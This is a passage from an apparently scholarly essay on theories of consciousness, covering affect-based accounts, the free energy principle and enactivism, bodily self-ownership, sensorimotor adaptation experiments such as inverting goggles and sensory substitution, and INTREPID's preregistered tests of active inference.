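The neuropsychologist Mark Solms thinks consciousness looks more mysterious than it is because researchers have taken vision as their main example. The brain can process images unconsciously, so one can always ask why seeing should feel like anything. But an unfelt feeling sounds like a contradiction. *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (Solms and Friston, 2018) therefore treats affect, which includes hunger, lust and surprise, as the basic form of consciousness. On this view, sights and thoughts are unconscious in themselves and become conscious only when affect activates them.

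Solms and Friston argue from brain anatomy. Structures deep in the brain keep people awake, and on their view being awake already feels like something. Affects can also occur without perceptions or thoughts, and even without a cortex, the brain's outer layer. The evidence for this includes children born with almost no cortex, who smile, laugh and cry in appropriate circumstances. The parts of the brainstem that keep people awake are also closely connected to those that regulate temperature and other bodily needs.

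The anatomy alone doesn't show whether the brainstem produces feeling or only switches the cortex on. The children are important because they suggest that it does more than switch the cortex on. Their behaviour is good evidence that they have feelings, but someone who doubts that brainstem activity is enough for feeling could argue that the brainstem produces such expressions without any feeling.

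The other half of the theory is Friston's mathematics, in which an animal expects to be in states where it can survive, and its free energy rises as it moves away from them. For a human, one such state is a body temperature between 36.5°C and 37.5°C. Solms and Friston propose that affect is a self-organising system's measurement of its own free energy, "considered subjectively". On their view, overheating feels bad to the person, while an observer would see a bodily system that needs correcting.

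Free energy can measure how well or badly things are going for an organism, but the phrase "considered subjectively" assumes the felt perspective that the theory was meant to explain. One of the paper's referees objected that the theory explains consciousness by its function, which is the kind of explanation the hard problem challenges. Solms and Friston reply that experience is less separable from the function of feeling than from the function of seeing. The word "feeling" does imply experience, but if the function is to detect a departure from a safe state and correct it, the body often performs it without any feeling. For instance, sensors in the arteries detect changes in blood pressure and adjust the heart rate all day without our noticing.

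### Does free energy capture what it is to be alive?

Solms and Friston take their account of life from the free energy principle, which Friston extended in 2013 from brains to living things in general. The account relies on a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates a system statistically from its surroundings. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, then

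p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

Once we know the state of the Markov blanket, we can learn nothing more about the external states from the internal ones. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the world affects the system, and active states, through which the system affects the world. To last, the system has to avoid improbable states, such as a body temperature of 45°C for a human. Keeping free energy low achieves this, because free energy can't fall below −ln p, where p is the probability of the state, and −ln p is high for improbable states.

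Many supporters of the principle have equated this picture with the enactive one. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) argue that active inference is "enactive inference". Others have compared a Markov blanket to a cell membrane, or described an autonomous system as a network of parts, each with its own blanket, inside one larger blanket.

Bogotá recounts the objections that Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer made in 2022. An organism's organisation lasts, while its material structure constantly changes. The mathematics doesn't require any part of a system to produce any other part, so it leaves out self-production. A Markov blanket is also a fact about probabilities, not something an organism makes. Much of what happens to organisms doesn't fit the picture of a world that affects them only through their senses. An astronaut's bones thin in space,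 but not because the astronaut senses weightlessness and responds to it.

It can also be unclear where the blanket is. Bogotá describes a model of two pendulums joined by a beam. The modellers treated the beam as the blanket between the pendulums, and critics asked why they hadn't chosen the atoms on the surface of each pendulum.

Di Paolo and colleagues think the deepest conflict concerns time. The original mathematics assumes that a system settles into a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in any given condition no longer changes. But living things develop, form habits and learn skills such as driving, which changes what they can do as well as how often they do it. On the enactive view, an adaptive organism sometimes has to alter the conditions that govern its own behaviour, so it can't remain in such a steady state.

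Defenders have a good reply to this objection. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) and *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) restate the principle in terms of the probability of whole paths through time, which doesn't require a steady state. Bogotá concludes that the principle can model adaptive behaviour after all, and recommends using it to describe processes that the enactive approach explains. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise identifies a living system by its organisation before describing it statistically. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means accepting that the mathematics alone doesn't determine which systems are alive.

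Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that if free energy minimisation applies to any stable object, it can't explain the purposes of living things in particular. Some supporters of the free energy principle have concluded that there is no specifically biological kind of purpose to explain. Nave instead concludes that the principle misses the instability and unpredictability that distinguish organisms from ordinary machines.

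Friston's own statement of the principle partly supports this criticism. He says in *The Physics of ‘As If’* that, at a suitable scale, the activity of nerve cells can be described exactly as inference, because the two are mathematically equivalent. If a similar description fits a pebble, as critics allege, something else has to explain the difference between a pebble and a person. Neither side's description of life mentions experience. Bogotá points out that when free energy theorists call living systems "sentient", they mean only that the systems respond to sensory impressions.

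### Owning a body

Seth and Friston distinguish several layers of selfhood: having a body, seeing the world from a particular place, controlling one's actions, having a life story, and being someone in the eyes of others. These layers usually go together, but illness and experiments can separate them. Interoception should matter most for the sense of having a body.

The best-known experiment on this is the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1998. Ten people sat with one hand hidden behind a screen and looked at a lifelike rubber hand while an experimenter stroked both hands with paintbrushes in the same rhythm. Many of them came to feel the touch where they saw the brush, and eight spontaneously described the rubber hand as their own. After the illusion, when people pointed to where they felt their hidden hand was, they tended to point too close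 to the rubber one. Stroking the hands out of time produces a much weaker effect. A predictive theorist can say that when a seen touch and a felt touch keep coinciding, the best explanation is that they are on the same hand.

Seth and Friston cite experiments that replace the brushes with signals from inside the body. When a virtual hand or body flashes in time with a person's heartbeat, people tend to experience it as more their own than when the flashes are out of time. Feedback based on breathing has a similar effect. This is good evidence that signals from inside the body affect the sense of owning a body. But the experiments change what people see, not how their brains control their hearts, so they support interoceptive inference in general more than the claim that control is what matters.

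Suggestion may explain part of these effects. In 2020, the psychologist Peter Lush and colleagues, including Seth, tested 353 people and found that those who responded more strongly to hypnotic suggestion also reported a stronger rubber hand illusion. The neuroscientist Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues replied that suggestibility affected people's ratings whether or not the strokes were in time, so it didn't explain the difference between the two conditions. But people who have only read about the procedure also expect a stronger illusion when the strokes are in time, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out suggestion. Suggestion may be less of a problem in the heartbeat experiments, because it is harder to tell whether a flash matches one's own pulse. Even so, researchers need to measure what participants expect before they can say how much of the effect depends on bodily signals.

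### A stable self among other people

People change a great deal over their lives but usually feel that they are the same person from day to day. In 2018, Seth and the psychologist Manos Tsakiris suggested that this feeling comes from the brain's task of keeping the body stable. If the brain's model of the self contains expectations that resist change, as an overheated animal's expectation of its normal temperature does, people should perceive themselves as more stable than they are and overlook slow changes, much as viewers miss changes in a picture. This is an attractive explanation of one feature of selfhood, but a stable sense of who one is may have little in common with a stable body temperature.

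Enactivists object to looking for the self only inside an individual. *Embodiment and sense-making in autism* applies the idea of autonomy to social interactions as well as to organisms, and calls what people do together in them "participatory sense-making". When two people meet in a narrow corridor, both may step to the left, then both to the right, so that the interaction briefly sustains itself although each wants to get past. The philosopher Miriam Kyselo has argued that a human self works in a similar way, by maintaining a balance between being distinct from other people and being connected to them. On this view, a shy person's sense of who they are consists partly in how they deal with others, not just in the effect others have had on them.

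That is a constitutive claim, and it is plausible for some layers of selfhood but less so for the sense of having a body. Nobody can be a trusted friend or feel humiliated without some relation to other people. But a person alone on a mountain still feels that their cold feet are their own, even if that person learned to tell themselves from others through other people's care.

Seth and Friston discuss a proposal about how this learning might begin. A baby that is being fed feels both its mother's touch and changes inside its own body. When she smiles at the baby without feeding it, the baby has to give less weight to the missing bodily signals to learn that she is the same person. According to the proposal, autistic babies have trouble doing this. The evidence is mixed. One study found that autistic people were worse than others at detecting their heartbeats but rated their own bodily awareness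 more highly, while another linked unusual interoception to difficulty in identifying emotions rather than to autism. On this proposal, other people are a cause of the sense of self, whereas Kyselo considers them part of it.

### Regulation without feeling

In dreamless sleep, a person's cells keep producing themselves, the immune system fights infections and the brainstem controls breathing. So the work of staying alive isn't always enough to produce feeling. An enactivist can answer that human experience also requires a nervous system organised in a particular way. But then the difference between sleeping and waking lies in what the nervous system is doing, and being alive may be only a precondition for experience.

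A better answer is that we feel our needs when reflexes can't meet them and the whole organism has to act. People hardly notice their breathing until they hold their breath. As carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, the urge to breathe becomes unpleasant and finally overwhelming. The body can release stored glucose without our noticing, but someone who has to find food feels hungry, and may have to weigh the hunger against tiredness or fear. This explains why feelings are urgent and pleasant or unpleasant, and why they compete with one another.

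However, a system could apparently weigh its needs without feeling them. A robot vacuum cleaner can stop cleaning a dirty floor to recharge its battery, and hardly anyone thinks it feels hungry. Enactivists can point out that the robot doesn't produce itself and has no needs of its own. This may be why running out of power isn't bad for the robot the way starvation is bad for an animal, but it doesn't explain why an animal that weighs its needs also feels them.

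The case that regulation is linked to the character of feelings is stronger. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by certain kinds of brain damage, say they feel pain but don't mind it, and may even smile when a doctor pricks them with a pin. They also make little effort to protect themselves. This suggests that the awfulness of pain depends on the body's drive to protect itself, but these people can still feel a sensation when that drive is missing. Solms could say that the sensation is conscious because the person is awake, and being awake is itself a kind of feeling. To test this, researchers would need a way to tell whether someone who is awake but has no urges, moods or emotions feels anything.

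## Does learning new links between movement and sensation change experience?

Researchers can easily change how a person's sensations depend on movement, whereas they can't take away a person's urges and moods to see whether any feeling remains. For example, goggles can turn the scene upside down, and a camera can send its picture to the skin of the back. If the sensorimotor theory is right that mastery of the links between movement and sensation determines what an experience is like, people who master the new links should come to have a different kind of experience.

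Testing this requires separate evidence about what people can do and what they experience. Someone wearing inverting goggles may learn to pour tea while the cup still looks upside down. If skill and experience change together, the result fits both the character claim and the causal claim. If either changes without the other, the result counts against the character claim.

### Upside-down goggles

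In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore a device that turned everything upside down and swapped left and right. According to *The world is upside down*, a history of such experiments, he wore it for 87 hours over seven days, with a narrow view through one eye. His own account doesn't clearly show that his vision righted itself, though psychologists often cite him as an example of this. Sight and touch seemed to agree best during quick, practised movements, and less well when he sat and watched. According to the same history, he thought the change in seeing was just an illusion.

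Ivo Kohler studied many kinds of distorting spectacles at Innsbruck. Between 1947 and 1954, five people there wore mirrors that turned their view upside down, for periods of five days to two weeks. They learned to get around very well, and some could cycle or ski. From about the third day, an object could look upright or inverted, depending on the context.

In Frankfurt in 1999, David Linden and colleagues were the first to check these reports with a task whose answer depends on how things look. Four men, three of them members of the research team, wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. By the third day they could walk without a stick, and later they cycled and found their way through a crowded department store. None of them reported that the world looked upright again.

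One test used shaded circles. A circle light at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, because people assume light comes from above, and turning it over makes it look like a hollow. Three of the men gave the answers expected for an inverted picture throughout. The fourth became inconsistent from the fifth day but, like the others, never reported upright vision. On the last day, the men still read upside-down print, which the goggles turned the right way up, faster than ordinary print. Brain scans showed no change in the maps of the visual field in the early visual cortex.

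The experiment suggests that people can learn to act well in an inverted world without the world coming to look upright. But it had only four participants, most of whom knew what it was testing, so it can't rule out that some people's vision does right itself. A sensorimotor theorist can also reply that the participants hadn't regained full mastery, since some still took about twice their normal time to copy a model in building bricks.

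Myin and Degenaar reply that the goggles move with the head but not with the eyes, so they change how visual sensation varies with head movements but preserve much of the relation between eye movements and sensation. The wearer has to learn some new contingencies while keeping many old ones, so experience should change in some ways and not in others. As wearers adapt, the scene stops swinging about when they turn their heads, which is a change in how things look. Myin and Degenaar add that when a chin rest keeps the head still, people seem to adapt only in where they feel their limbs to be.

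This explains the results well, but it weakens the prediction. Unless the theory specifies in advance which links between movement and sensation make a thing look upright, any mixture of change and continuity in experience will seem to confirm it.

Goggles that swap only left and right raise a similar problem. In 1962 James Taylor described a wearer who trained intensively and began to see a ghostly second version of each object in its true position. After much cycling, the wearer saw buildings on the correct side, but the writing on their signs still looked reversed until he practised reading. Charles Harris doubted that vision had changed. He thought that the right hand, which looks as if it is on the left, comes to *feel* as if it is there too, and that the reversed scene merely becomes familiar.

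In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë point out that someone who had made only the first of Harris's two adjustments would keep making mistakes, such as putting a wedding ring on the wrong hand. Someone who had made both would have exactly the same know-how as a person whose vision had righted itself, and Hurley and Noë predict that the two would also have the same experiences. But this prediction follows from their theory, so it can't count as evidence for the theory. Harris can say that familiarity makes people bad at describing how things look. That is a good reason to prefer tests like the shaded circles to asking people whether the world seems normal.

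### Colours that depend on where one looks

Eye movements are normally unrelated to an object's colour. Bompas and O'Regan (2006), in *More evidence for sensorimotor adaptation in color perception*, introduced a link between them. For 40 minutes, people looked back and forth between a red patch on the left and a green patch on the right. Afterwards, for two yellow patches to look the same, the left one had to be slightly redder and the right one slightly greener. People had begun to discount the red that came with looking left. The effect didn't occur if they kept their eyes still during the 40 minutes, and it depended on the direction the eyes moved, not on where they ended up.

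Richters and Eskew (2009), in *Quantifying the effect of natural and arbitrary sensorimotor contingencies on chromatic judgments*, repeated the experiment and measured the size of the shift in standard deviations of a single observer's judgements. A shift of 1 would be as large as the usual scatter in that person's answers.

| What accompanied the colours during training | Observers | Average shift away from the paired colour |
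|---|---|---|
| Looking left (red) and right (green) | 15 | 0.39 |
| Looking left (green) and right (red) | 10 | 0.40 |
| Looking up (blue) and down (yellow) | 7 | 0.55 |
| Low and high tones, with no eye movement | 15 | 0.03 |

The first of these shifts is about twice the smallest red-green difference that highly practised observers can detect. Before training, observers had tended to call the left spots redder, apparently because the screen was very slightly uneven, so the first result could have been this bias wearing off. The second experiment reversed the colours, and the shift reversed too, which rules this out. Pairing tones with colours had no reliable effect, even after about a thousand pairings. This suggests that movement matters in a way that another sensation doesn't, but the comparison isn't perfect, because observers in the tone experiment also did a different training task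 and looked at spots in the centre of the screen.

A lifetime of seeing blue sky when looking up didn't produce the same effect. People with this experience should discount some blue when they look up, so a neutral spot should seem yellowish. Before training, the observers in the third experiment instead tended to judge such spots as bluer. Richters and Eskew suggest that the link between looking up and seeing blue may be too weak around Boston, or that people's idea that "up" goes with "blue" influenced their answers.

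These experiments are good evidence for the causal claim, because people's reports of a patch's colour depended on how they had moved their eyes while learning. They give less support to the character claim. The observers pressed buttons to say which spot was redder, and their answers may reflect experience or judgement. The brain could be using its eye-movement commands to correct a predictable error in the signal, a kind of correction that a camera could also make. The training also changed how much red people saw in a patch, but not what red looks like.

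For *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*, by Grush, Jaswal and colleagues, two of the researchers wore goggles fed by a video camera and a computer that swapped the colours, so that red things looked blue, blue things green and green things red. One wore them for several hours a day for a week, and the other continuously for six days. A tomato looked blue through the goggles but still behaved like a red thing when the light changed or someone turned it. If looking red consists in behaving that way, the tomato should eventually have looked red again.

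It didn't, but colour constancy, the tendency of things to keep the same apparent colour under different lighting, did change. When the men first put the goggles on, blocks seemed to change colour as they turned them, and switching on an office light changed the colour of everything in the room. After a few days, colours became stable again. When the man who had worn the goggles continuously took them off, he lost constancy again. He spent several minutes flicking a light switch and watching the room change colour, though nobody else noticed a change.

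So the two men mastered at least some of the new contingencies and their experience became more stable, but the colours stayed swapped. Grush and colleagues stress that this is a pilot study, and six days is short compared with a lifetime of seeing tomatoes as red. The study also didn't fully test O'Regan and Noë's account, on which the feel of red depends partly on how the signal changes as the eye moves. The wearer's eyes were receiving blue light from the display, so the signal changed in the way that goes with blue. Grush and colleagues hold that eye movements make no difference to the patterns that matter here, but a sensorimotor theorist could disagree. The result is still awkward for anyone who thinks that the behaviour of surfaces in changing light is enough to determine how a colour looks.

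### Seeing with the skin

In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported that blind people could learn to recognise objects through a device that turned a camera's picture into a pattern of touches. The user wears the camera on the head or shoulder or moves it by hand, and a grid of vibrators or electrodes on the back or thigh produces the touches. At first people feel only tickling on the skin. After practice, sometimes only a few minutes, they begin to describe objects in front of them, some partly hidden behind others. But if the camera stays still or someone else moves it, they report only touches.

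Users can find objects, tell kinds of object apart and move around without bumping into things, but it is harder to say whether they see. Hurley and Noë argue that users' experience is at least like vision, because the rules linking movement to sensation are similar. Things loom as the user approaches, swing to the right when the user turns left, and disappear behind other things, none of which happens when a hand closes around a cup. But users can still feel the vibrations if they attend to their skin. Critics of the sensorimotor theory, including Ned Block and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, take this to show that the experience is still one of touch.

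Myin and Degenaar reply that the device adds new contingencies without removing the old ones, so the skin should keep its old feel alongside the new experience of space. König, Schumann and colleagues (2016) mention in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* that using such a device may instead be more like reading. A fluent reader attends to the story and hardly notices the letters, but doesn't hear the words just because a voice could have conveyed the same story. Similarly, a user might quickly understand by touch where things are without having anything like a visual experience of them.

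The reading comparison explains why users still feel the vibrations, while the sensorimotor account better explains why they describe things as looming and blocking one another. They mostly describe spatial layout, which is part of the structure of experience. The reports give little reason to think that users experience anything like the brightness or colour of ordinary sight, although the devices could hardly convey colour anyway.

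The most striking evidence is that people need to control the camera, but this fits the causal claim too. Someone who moves the camera knows which changes come from the movement and which come from the world, and can use this to work out where things are. Someone who receives similar touches but doesn't control the camera lacks that information.

### A sense of north

The feelSpace belt signals the direction of magnetic north, which humans have no sense organ to detect. It contains a compass and a ring of 30 vibrators. The vibrator nearest to north buzzes continuously, so the buzz moves round the waist as the wearer turns. König and colleagues asked nine people to wear the belt whenever they were awake for seven weeks, and to spend about an hour and a half a day moving around outdoors. Five others trained for the same time without a belt.

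The wearers' descriptions of space changed. Their agreement with statements about space, such as always being aware of where they were in relation to home, rose by about 0.1 points a week on a five-point scale, while the other group's hardly changed. One wearer wrote that space was getting "wider and deeper", extending past what was in view. Eight of the nine wearers said they had developed a new sense of space, and nobody in the other group did. Kaspar, König and colleagues (2014), in *The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation*, describe these reports in more detail. The wearers experienced places and objects as lying in a certain direction, but didn't come to feel magnetism. They increasingly took the buzz as information about north, not as a vibration.

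Their behaviour changed less. In one test, people walked a winding route of about 20 metres while memorising numbers, then tried to return to where they had started. Neither the belt nor the training made a significant difference. König and colleagues suggest that the balance organs were a good enough guide on such a short route. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* describes a later experiment in a realistic virtual environment. Belt users learned more about compass directions and the layout of the place and, to a lesser degree, about routes, although people varied a great deal.

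The sleep and brain-scan results are harder to interpret. Wearers had more rapid-eye-movement sleep on the first night of training, which may indicate that they were learning a skill. Activity in some areas involved in planning movement fell over the seven weeks, but the wearers' scans didn't change significantly more than the other group's, so the drop can't be attributed to the belt.

In the belt study, people reported new experiences without doing measurably better at the original task. This is almost the reverse of the Frankfurt goggle experiment, where behaviour improved but vision did not turn upright. The belt wearers may still have learned a skill that the test missed, since they used the belt every day. A greater problem is that they knew the device was meant to give them a new sense, while the comparison group had no device. A belt that signalled random directions, or one whose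 signal the wearer received while someone else steered, would help to separate the effects of expectation, information and action.

### When the brain is rewired

After injury, blindness or surgery, parts of the brain can receive signals they don't usually receive. Hurley and Noë call it *dominance* if a brain area then goes on producing its old kind of experience, and *deference* if it starts producing the kind that suits the new signal.

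Phantom limbs are their example of dominance. When their face is stroked, some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the missing arm as well as on the face. Signals from the face seem to have spread into the neighbouring patch of cortex, which used to respond to the arm and still produces feelings of touch on the arm.

Blind people who read Braille show deference. In people who lost their sight at birth or early in childhood, the visual cortex is active as they read. When researchers briefly disrupted it with a magnetic pulse, the readers made mistakes and felt as if dots were missing or had been added. The same pulse has no effect on touch in sighted people, though it can disturb their vision. So in these blind readers, activity in the visual cortex contributes to the experience of touch.

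The third example comes from newborn ferrets in which surgeons rerouted nerves from the eye to the auditory cortex. Cells there formed a map of the visual field, and some began to respond to the orientation of lines. The surgeons had rewired only one side of the brain, so they could train the animals to tell lights from sounds using the normal side. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets responded as they would to a light, not a sound. The ferrets can't report whether this was like seeing, so the Braille readers are better evidence about experience.

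Hurley and Noë consider two simple explanations of the difference: areas might defer when signals cross from one sense to another, or when the rewiring happens early in life. The first rule seems to fail for some people who see colours when they hear words. If signals from hearing reach their colour areas, those areas still produce experiences of colour. The second rule may be partly true, since people who went blind at 14 or 15 didn't show the same activity in the visual cortex when reading Braille as people who went blind earlier. But even if either rule held without exception, we would still want to know why.

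Hurley and Noë propose that an area defers when the rerouting changes the contingencies in a systematic way and the person or animal can explore them. The Braille reader moves a finger and the ferret moves its eyes, so the new signals become part of a familiar pattern of touching or seeing. With phantom limbs, the experimenter usually does the stroking. The signal is then unconnected to anything the person does, or "dangling" in their terms, and the old feeling persists. They predict that if amputees stroked their own faces while watching in a mirror, they would stop feeling the touch in the missing arm and feel it only in the face. Coloured hearing remains a problem for Hurley and Noë, because it can last a lifetime in people who are as active as anyone else. They suggest that the colours may be dangling too, but admit that they haven't worked out an explanation.

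The main rival to this account appeals only to brain plasticity. Noë has used the ferrets to argue that experience can vary while the neural activity underlying it stays the same. *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010), a blog post, objects that the surgery changes the internal structure of the auditory cortex. If that cortex becomes organised like visual cortex, a neural theorist can use the new organisation to explain why the ferrets see. The objection is right about the ferrets, because only the location of the activity stays the same. Hurley and Noë's joint argument is more careful, since they accept that every difference in experience may go with some neural difference. They argue that identifying this neural difference wouldn't explain why it goes with seeing instead of hearing. *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* calls their reasoning the "variable neural correlates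 argument" and discusses it as a case for counting the body and the world as part of the machinery of consciousness.

Plasticity and sensorimotor learning may work together, but the two explanations predict different outcomes for an animal that receives visual signals without controlling them. The researchers who rewired the ferrets thought that the pattern of activity coming from the eye could shape the cortex. If so, a rewired ferret that received a normal stream of images regardless of how it moved should develop much the same visual cortex. On Hurley and Noë's account, its auditory cortex should defer less or not at all. Hurley and Noë also ask what Braille readers would feel if researchers stimulated their visual cortex while they were not reading. If they felt touches on their fingertips, present action wouldn't be necessary for the new kind of experience, though past action might be.

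### Cause or constituent?

In *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*, Blackmore (2001) proposed harder tests. In one, people would wear goggles that completely scrambled the picture, leaving them effectively blind at first. If O'Regan and Noë are right, the wearers should learn to see again about as easily as people learn to cope with an inverted image, because the rules linking movement to stimulation would be just as regular. Success would strongly support the idea that vision can be built from those rules. But it wouldn't settle whether mastering them is part of seeing, since the brain might just have learned to unscramble the picture.

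In Blackmore's most direct test, one person moves their eyes freely around a scene while another receives exactly the same changing images but can't affect them by moving their own eyes. Blackmore thinks O'Regan and Noë must predict that the second person will be blind. If that person could see normally, theories on which seeing requires moment-to-moment control of one's input would be false. The result wouldn't refute O'Regan and colleagues' later version, because it requires only implicit knowledge, which an adult would already have.

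An experiment that takes action away can therefore show that experience depends on action, but not whether action causes experience or is part of it. To go further, researchers would have to get people to master new links between movement and sensation completely, then see whether their experience kept its old character. The colour-swapping goggles come closest to this test. A better version would recruit people with no stake in the theory, last for months, and track their eyes so that the display could also imitate how signals from a red object change as the eye moves. If the wearers then picked out ripe tomatoes as quickly and accurately as ever, but the tomatoes still looked blue, it would be very hard to maintain that mastery of these links determines what it is like to see red.

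## Does acting change what we are conscious of from moment to moment?

People may need weeks to master a new link between movement and sensation, but they move their eyes several times a second. If action also shapes experience over such short periods, looking towards something should affect how soon a person becomes conscious of it, even when the image on the retina stays the same. Blackmore proposed testing this by giving one person the images that another person's eye movements produce. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder test, in which each person receives a replay of their own eye movements.

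The test belongs to INTREPID, a collaboration in which supporters of three rival theories agreed on experiments and recorded their predictions in advance. The first is the minimal theory based on active inference. The second, integrated information theory, identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects inside a highly integrated system, such as part of the brain. The third, neurorepresentationalism, is another form of predictive processing, in which experience arises when the brain combines simple features into a rich model that draws on several senses. On this theory, movement is important for experience but not essential, according to the University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID*.

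### A face that disappears

When someone stares at a dot while a pattern moves across the screen, a stationary object off to one side can vanish from awareness for a few seconds, although it is still there. This is motion-induced blindness. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments the object is a grey photograph of a face, about a fist's width from the dot at arm's length, and the pattern is a rotating grid of crosses. A trial runs as follows:

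1. The participant looks at the dot and presses a button when the face has completely vanished.
2. Between half a second and a second later, the dot changes colour.
3. In the active condition, the participant looks at the place where the face was. In the passive condition, the participant keeps looking at the dot while the computer moves the whole display, so that the face travels to the centre of gaze. The computer copies this motion from an eye movement in an earlier active trial.
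4. The participant reports whether or when the face has come back.

The image therefore crosses the retina in the same way in both conditions. Experiment A measures how long the face takes to reappear. In Experiment B, the computer removes the face when the participant's gaze crosses an invisible circle around it. The circle grows after trials in which the participant saw the face and shrinks after trials in which they didn't, until the computer finds the size at which they see it in half the trials. A larger circle removes the face earlier, so a participant who still sees the face with a larger circle needs only a briefer glimpse. Participants who saw the face also say whether a photograph shown afterwards matches it, and how sure they are.

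Laboratories in Melbourne and Jena are running the experiments with the same materials. They will stop once 55 people have met the criteria for inclusion, a number that should give at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they expect. The three theories make these predictions about the active condition compared with the passive one:

| Theory | Time until the face reappears | Size of the circle | Confidence |
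|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | Shorter | Larger | High |
| Neurorepresentationalism | Shorter or the same | Larger or the same | Medium |
| Integrated information theory | Shorter or the same | Larger or the same | Low |

Active inference requires a difference, while the two rival theories only allow for one, because moving the eyes may make people more alert or stimulate the visual cortex. If the face takes as long or longer to return in the active condition, Robinson and colleagues will count this as strong evidence against their theory. Equal or better performance in the passive condition of Experiment B would also count against it.

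We would therefore learn more from a failure than from a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that active inference gives a probability of 0.9 to a faster return and 0.1 to no difference, while a rival theory gives 0.5 to each. A faster return would favour active inference by less than two to one (0.9 to 0.5), while no difference would favour the rival by five to one (0.5 to 0.1).

The laboratories were still collecting data when the protocol appeared in December 2025, and INTREPID had published no results from these experiments by early December 2026. The consortium plans to combine the results with those from experiments aimed at the other theories. One of those experiments, described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, mainly tests integrated information theory's prediction that differences in the brain's connections distort the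 space people experience even where no neural activity occurs. A scientist with a minor role in INTREPID wrote in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* that a theory's main supporters probably won't change their minds whatever happens, but that other people might.

Even a clear success would leave some doubt about whether acting changes experience. In Experiment A, a person who has just moved their eyes knows exactly when the face should appear, and may press the button sooner without seeing the face any sooner. The analysis also excludes responses more than a second after the dot changes colour, which could hide a very long delay in the passive condition. Experiment B doesn't depend on quick responses, and its matching question tests what people have taken in. But both experiments measure access, since participants have to report what they saw.

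The brain's commands to the eyes may also contribute less than one might assume. During a rapid eye movement the image sweeps across the retina, yet people hardly notice the sweep. *Static masks and saccadic velocity profile jointly reduce perceived motion* describes simulated sweeps shown to people whose eyes were still. A stationary image before or after the sweep greatly reduced the motion they saw, so vision alone can produce some of the effect that one might credit to motor commands. However, *Active vision modulates early cortical stages of visual processing* reports that an earlier glimpse of an object affected activity in the visual cortex much more when people moved their eyes than when they watched a replay. This is evidence that eye movements affect visual processing, but not that they affect experience.

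### When attention counts as action

In a replay experiment, attention shifts even though the eyes stay still. Robinson and colleagues expect the face to return in the passive condition too, because it ends up at the centre of gaze and draws attention. Active inference treats this attention as a covert action, so the passive condition still involves some action, though less than the active one.

This matters because the theory's main claim is that conscious content *never* changes without active inference. The experiments test only a weaker consequence, that changes should be slower when there is less active inference. In *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure (2026) warns that supporters of a theory of consciousness can credit a success to the whole theory while blaming a failure on some detail of the measurement, and proposes that a success should support a claim only if the opposite result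 would have counted against that claim. By this standard, a faster return of the face would support the claim that looking speeds up changes in experience. It would give little support to the claim that every change requires active inference, because a defender could explain a failure by saying that covert attention made up for the missing eye movement.

Alertness raises the same problem. The researchers will record heart rate and pupil size, which reflect alertness. If the face returns sooner in the active condition, but the difference disappears once they allow for alertness, a neurorepresentationalist could conclude that moving the eyes only made people slightly more alert. Robinson and colleagues could answer that this alertness is itself a kind of mental action, and so part of what their theory requires.

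The main claim is difficult to test. For example, when someone absorbed in a book hears a door slam, their experience changes even though they didn't decide to listen. If having their attention captured by the noise counts as action, the example fits the theory, but then it is hard to think of a change in experience that would refute the theory. If it doesn't count as action, the example looks like a counterexample.

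Robinson and colleagues say that interpretation, imagery and the brain's top-down predictions need not involve choosing a policy, so a daydream that drifted from one scene to another without choosing one would refute their theory. To recognise such a case, however, researchers would need a way to detect mental action without relying on the change in experience that mental action is supposed to explain. Robinson and colleagues also think it may be impossible to stop all active inference in a person without making them unconscious.

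Existing evidence that attention and awareness can vary independently doesn't settle the matter. ARDC, an Australian research-data organisation, lists an experiment in which people watched four objects that seemed to disappear while still on the screen. Measures of attention rose when the objects became invisible. This is a problem for the view that attending to a thing is enough to make it visible, but the minimal theory is only that a change in content requires active inference. Robinson and colleagues add that their notion of attention is broader than the usual one, and accept that they would still have to show how it fits such findings.

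*The inner screen model of consciousness (2023)* makes the more cautious claim that people can experience only what they are able to attend to. On this view, a person can be conscious of a ticking clock that they could attend to but don't. The claim is plausible, but people's reports could never disprove it, because people can report only what they can attend to.

Whyte and colleagues acknowledge the worry that active inference is flexible enough to fit any result. They reply that its models share many assumptions. Nearly all of them, for example, explain attention as an increase in the precision that the brain gives to the link between a cause and the sensations it produces. If some effect of attention didn't fit this account, theorists would have to revise most of their models, including many that have nothing to do with consciousness. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories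 of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by the leaders of the three INTREPID theories, likewise distinguishes predictions that come from a theory's core from those that depend on auxiliary assumptions. So the theory can still be refuted if attention counts as action, but it would take many contrary experiments.

### Colours that fade when the eyes stay still

Visual experience changes when the eyes stop moving. If a person stares at a cross with blurred patches of colour around it, the patches gradually fade into the background, then return as soon as the person looks around. The Swiss physician Ignaz Troxler described this effect in 1804. The usual explanation is adaptation, in which nerve cells respond less and less to a signal that doesn't change.

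Parr, Corcoran and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual awareness and active inference*, suggest that the patches fade because the viewer becomes less certain about them. Their simulated viewer believes that things can change unpredictably, so it grows less sure of a patch's colour the longer it goes without looking at it. When free to look around, it keeps choosing the patch it is least sure of, and its beliefs stay accurate. When given a strong preference for looking at the cross, it stops exploring and soon considers all the possible colours equally likely.

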